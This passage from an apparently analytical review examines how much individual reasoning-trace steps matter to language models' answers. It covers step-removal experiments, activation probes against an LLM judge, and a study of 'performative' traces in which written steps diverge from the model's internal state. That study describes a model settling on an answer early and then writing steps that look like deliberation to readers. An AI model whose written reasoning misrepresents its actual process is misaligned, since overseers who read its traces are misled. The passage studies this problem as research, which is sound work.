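4. Removed further steps for as long as the model stayed that accurate and did not find the remaining text too improbable.

The steps that survive are the important ones. How many survive depends on the order of removal, so the researchers tried three orders. One used gradients, which measure how sensitive later text is to each step, one used a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the steps, and one was random. The gradient order left 18% to 31% of the shortened trace, the random order 22% to 33%, and Gemini's order 31% to 43%. Gemini's order did worse than the random one, leaving more of the trace for every model on both sets of problems. The gradient order beat the random one in nine of the ten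 comparisons, though only by a few percentage points.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested how well different methods could tell important steps from removable ones. They left out steps between these extremes and used equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the step alone or the whole trace | at most about 60% |
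| Probe on activations, when the model read only the step | 57–76% |
| Probe on activations, when the model read the step after the earlier text | 80–84% |

Gradients helped determine the labels, so the probe might have learned to recognise the gradient method's biases. To check this, the researchers trained probes on labels from the random order instead, and accuracy was still 75% to 83%.

The difference between the two probes is good evidence that a step's wording is not enough to determine its effect on the answer. In traces from GPT-OSS-20B, for example, "Let's analyze region" was removable and "Let's compute vectors" was not, although both introduce what comes next. The probe classified both correctly.

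The comparison with Gemini is harder to interpret. The probes learned from many labelled steps, while Gemini received only instructions. Those instructions define a removable step partly as one whose deletion leaves every later sentence logically supported, but the labels depend on whether a model still answers correctly after losing many steps at once. Gemini could therefore have followed its instructions perfectly and still disagreed with the labels.

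Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to predict a step's importance, but another of their experiments is evidence against this. They had one model read traces written by a different model, and trained a probe on the reader's activations. This probe predicted importance about as well as a probe on the writer's activations. The reader received only text, so the text must contain most of the information the probe used. The difficulty seems to be getting a judge to extract and report that information.

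### Changing a single step

In a separate experiment, Nikankin and colleagues changed one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the change did not meaningfully affect whether the model answered correctly. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. Their measure was also coarse, because it used five sampled answers and so could not register a change smaller than 20 percentage points.

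This finding is compatible with the jump from 52% to 94% in the geometry trace, since rollouts and removal can give different results for the same step. In the base-16 example, the decision to convert to decimal has a large effect when the model writes it, but once the trace also contains the result, 19, an analyst can delete the decision without changing the answer.

### Are labels from activations a fair standard?

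Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, also compared readers' judgements with activations, but studied timing. At each step, they used the activations to estimate how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. A program sorted the mismatches into five types. In "premature convergence", the model settles on the answer at least two steps before stating it. In "confabulated steps", which made up 58% of the detected mismatches, the text and the activations don't match on whether the model has reached the answer, but the model's preference hardly changes during the step.

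Three language-model judges then labelled 300 cases. Each pair of judges agreed on 77% to 82% of the cases, but the majority label matched the program's in only 24%. The judges chose "premature convergence" 82% of the time. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that what a model writes after settling on an answer looks like real deliberation to a reader.

The 24% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. The judges gave one label to a whole response, while the program labelled individual steps. A model that settles on its answer early will often write many more steps before stating it, so a judge could correctly report premature convergence where the program counted a dozen confabulated steps. The types also overlap. In one audit, 68% of mismatched steps met the criteria for more than one type, and the program never detected premature convergence without also detecting another type. Li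 and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The judges also saw summary signals from the program, so the comparison did not test what they could detect from the text alone.

Agreement between the judges is less impressive than it looks, because one label was so common. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36.

The estimate from activations also has limits, because it can stay low through the reasoning that produces an answer and rise only when the model states it. In one trace, a model used a standard inequality to show that an expression is always at least 16. The estimated probability of the answer was still zero at that step, then jumped to one at the next, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

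Li and colleagues also tested whether confabulated steps affect the answer. They cut traces at either a confabulated step or a nearby one and had the model answer from there. On logical deduction puzzles, accuracy was 8 points higher when they cut at the confabulated step, which suggests that the model no longer needed the text that followed. Accuracy did not differ on MATH problems. The labels may therefore carry some information about a step's effect on some tasks, but on mathematics they are a poor standard for judging whether a reader has recognised that effect.

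### What function labels can still show

Function labels can accurately describe how a trace is organised without predicting how each step affected the answer, so most of this evidence doesn't show that the labels are wrong. For example, ThinkARM's labels show that a reasoning model devotes far more of its text to exploring and verifying than an ordinary model does, and this holds whether or not a particular check changed anything. Roles can also matter in training. Gandhi and colleagues found that training a model on solutions with backtracking and verification helped it learn later, even when those solutions reached wrong answers.

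Labels can also differ in average importance, as uncertainty management and other categories do in the published rankings, even when a label can't be used to pick out the steps that cause the difference. Suppose a set of traces has 1,000 steps, 100 of them uncertainty management, and the consequential steps are distributed as follows.

| Label | Steps | Consequential steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
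| Uncertainty management | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All others | 900 | 9 | 1% |

Uncertainty management steps are five times as likely to be consequential as other steps, but an analyst who flagged all 100 of them would be wrong about 95 and would miss nine of the 14 consequential steps. A category can also combine very different events. In the ReasonOps study, most backtracking rechecked a single claim, so an average for backtracking mixes many small checks with a few changes of strategy.

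This defence supports claims about groups of steps, but it doesn't justify inferring that a particular self-check corrected an answer just because it reads like a correction. Some evidence also counts against the labels for groups of steps. Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort steps by how strongly single changes disturbed the model's later activations, and found no pattern that would support a set of functional types. They also searched steps for phrases associated with planning, verification, computation and recall, and none of these categories correlated strongly with their probe's predictions. Keywords are a crude substitute for labels that take account of context, so it remains unclear how much careful labels would add.

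Du and colleagues' published rollouts could help answer that question. A researcher could train one critic on only the label and position of each step, another on the text, and a third on all three. If adding labels to position improved predictions on new problems, the labels would carry some information about individual steps. If they didn't improve the predictions of a critic that already had the text, they would still be useful as a summary for people.
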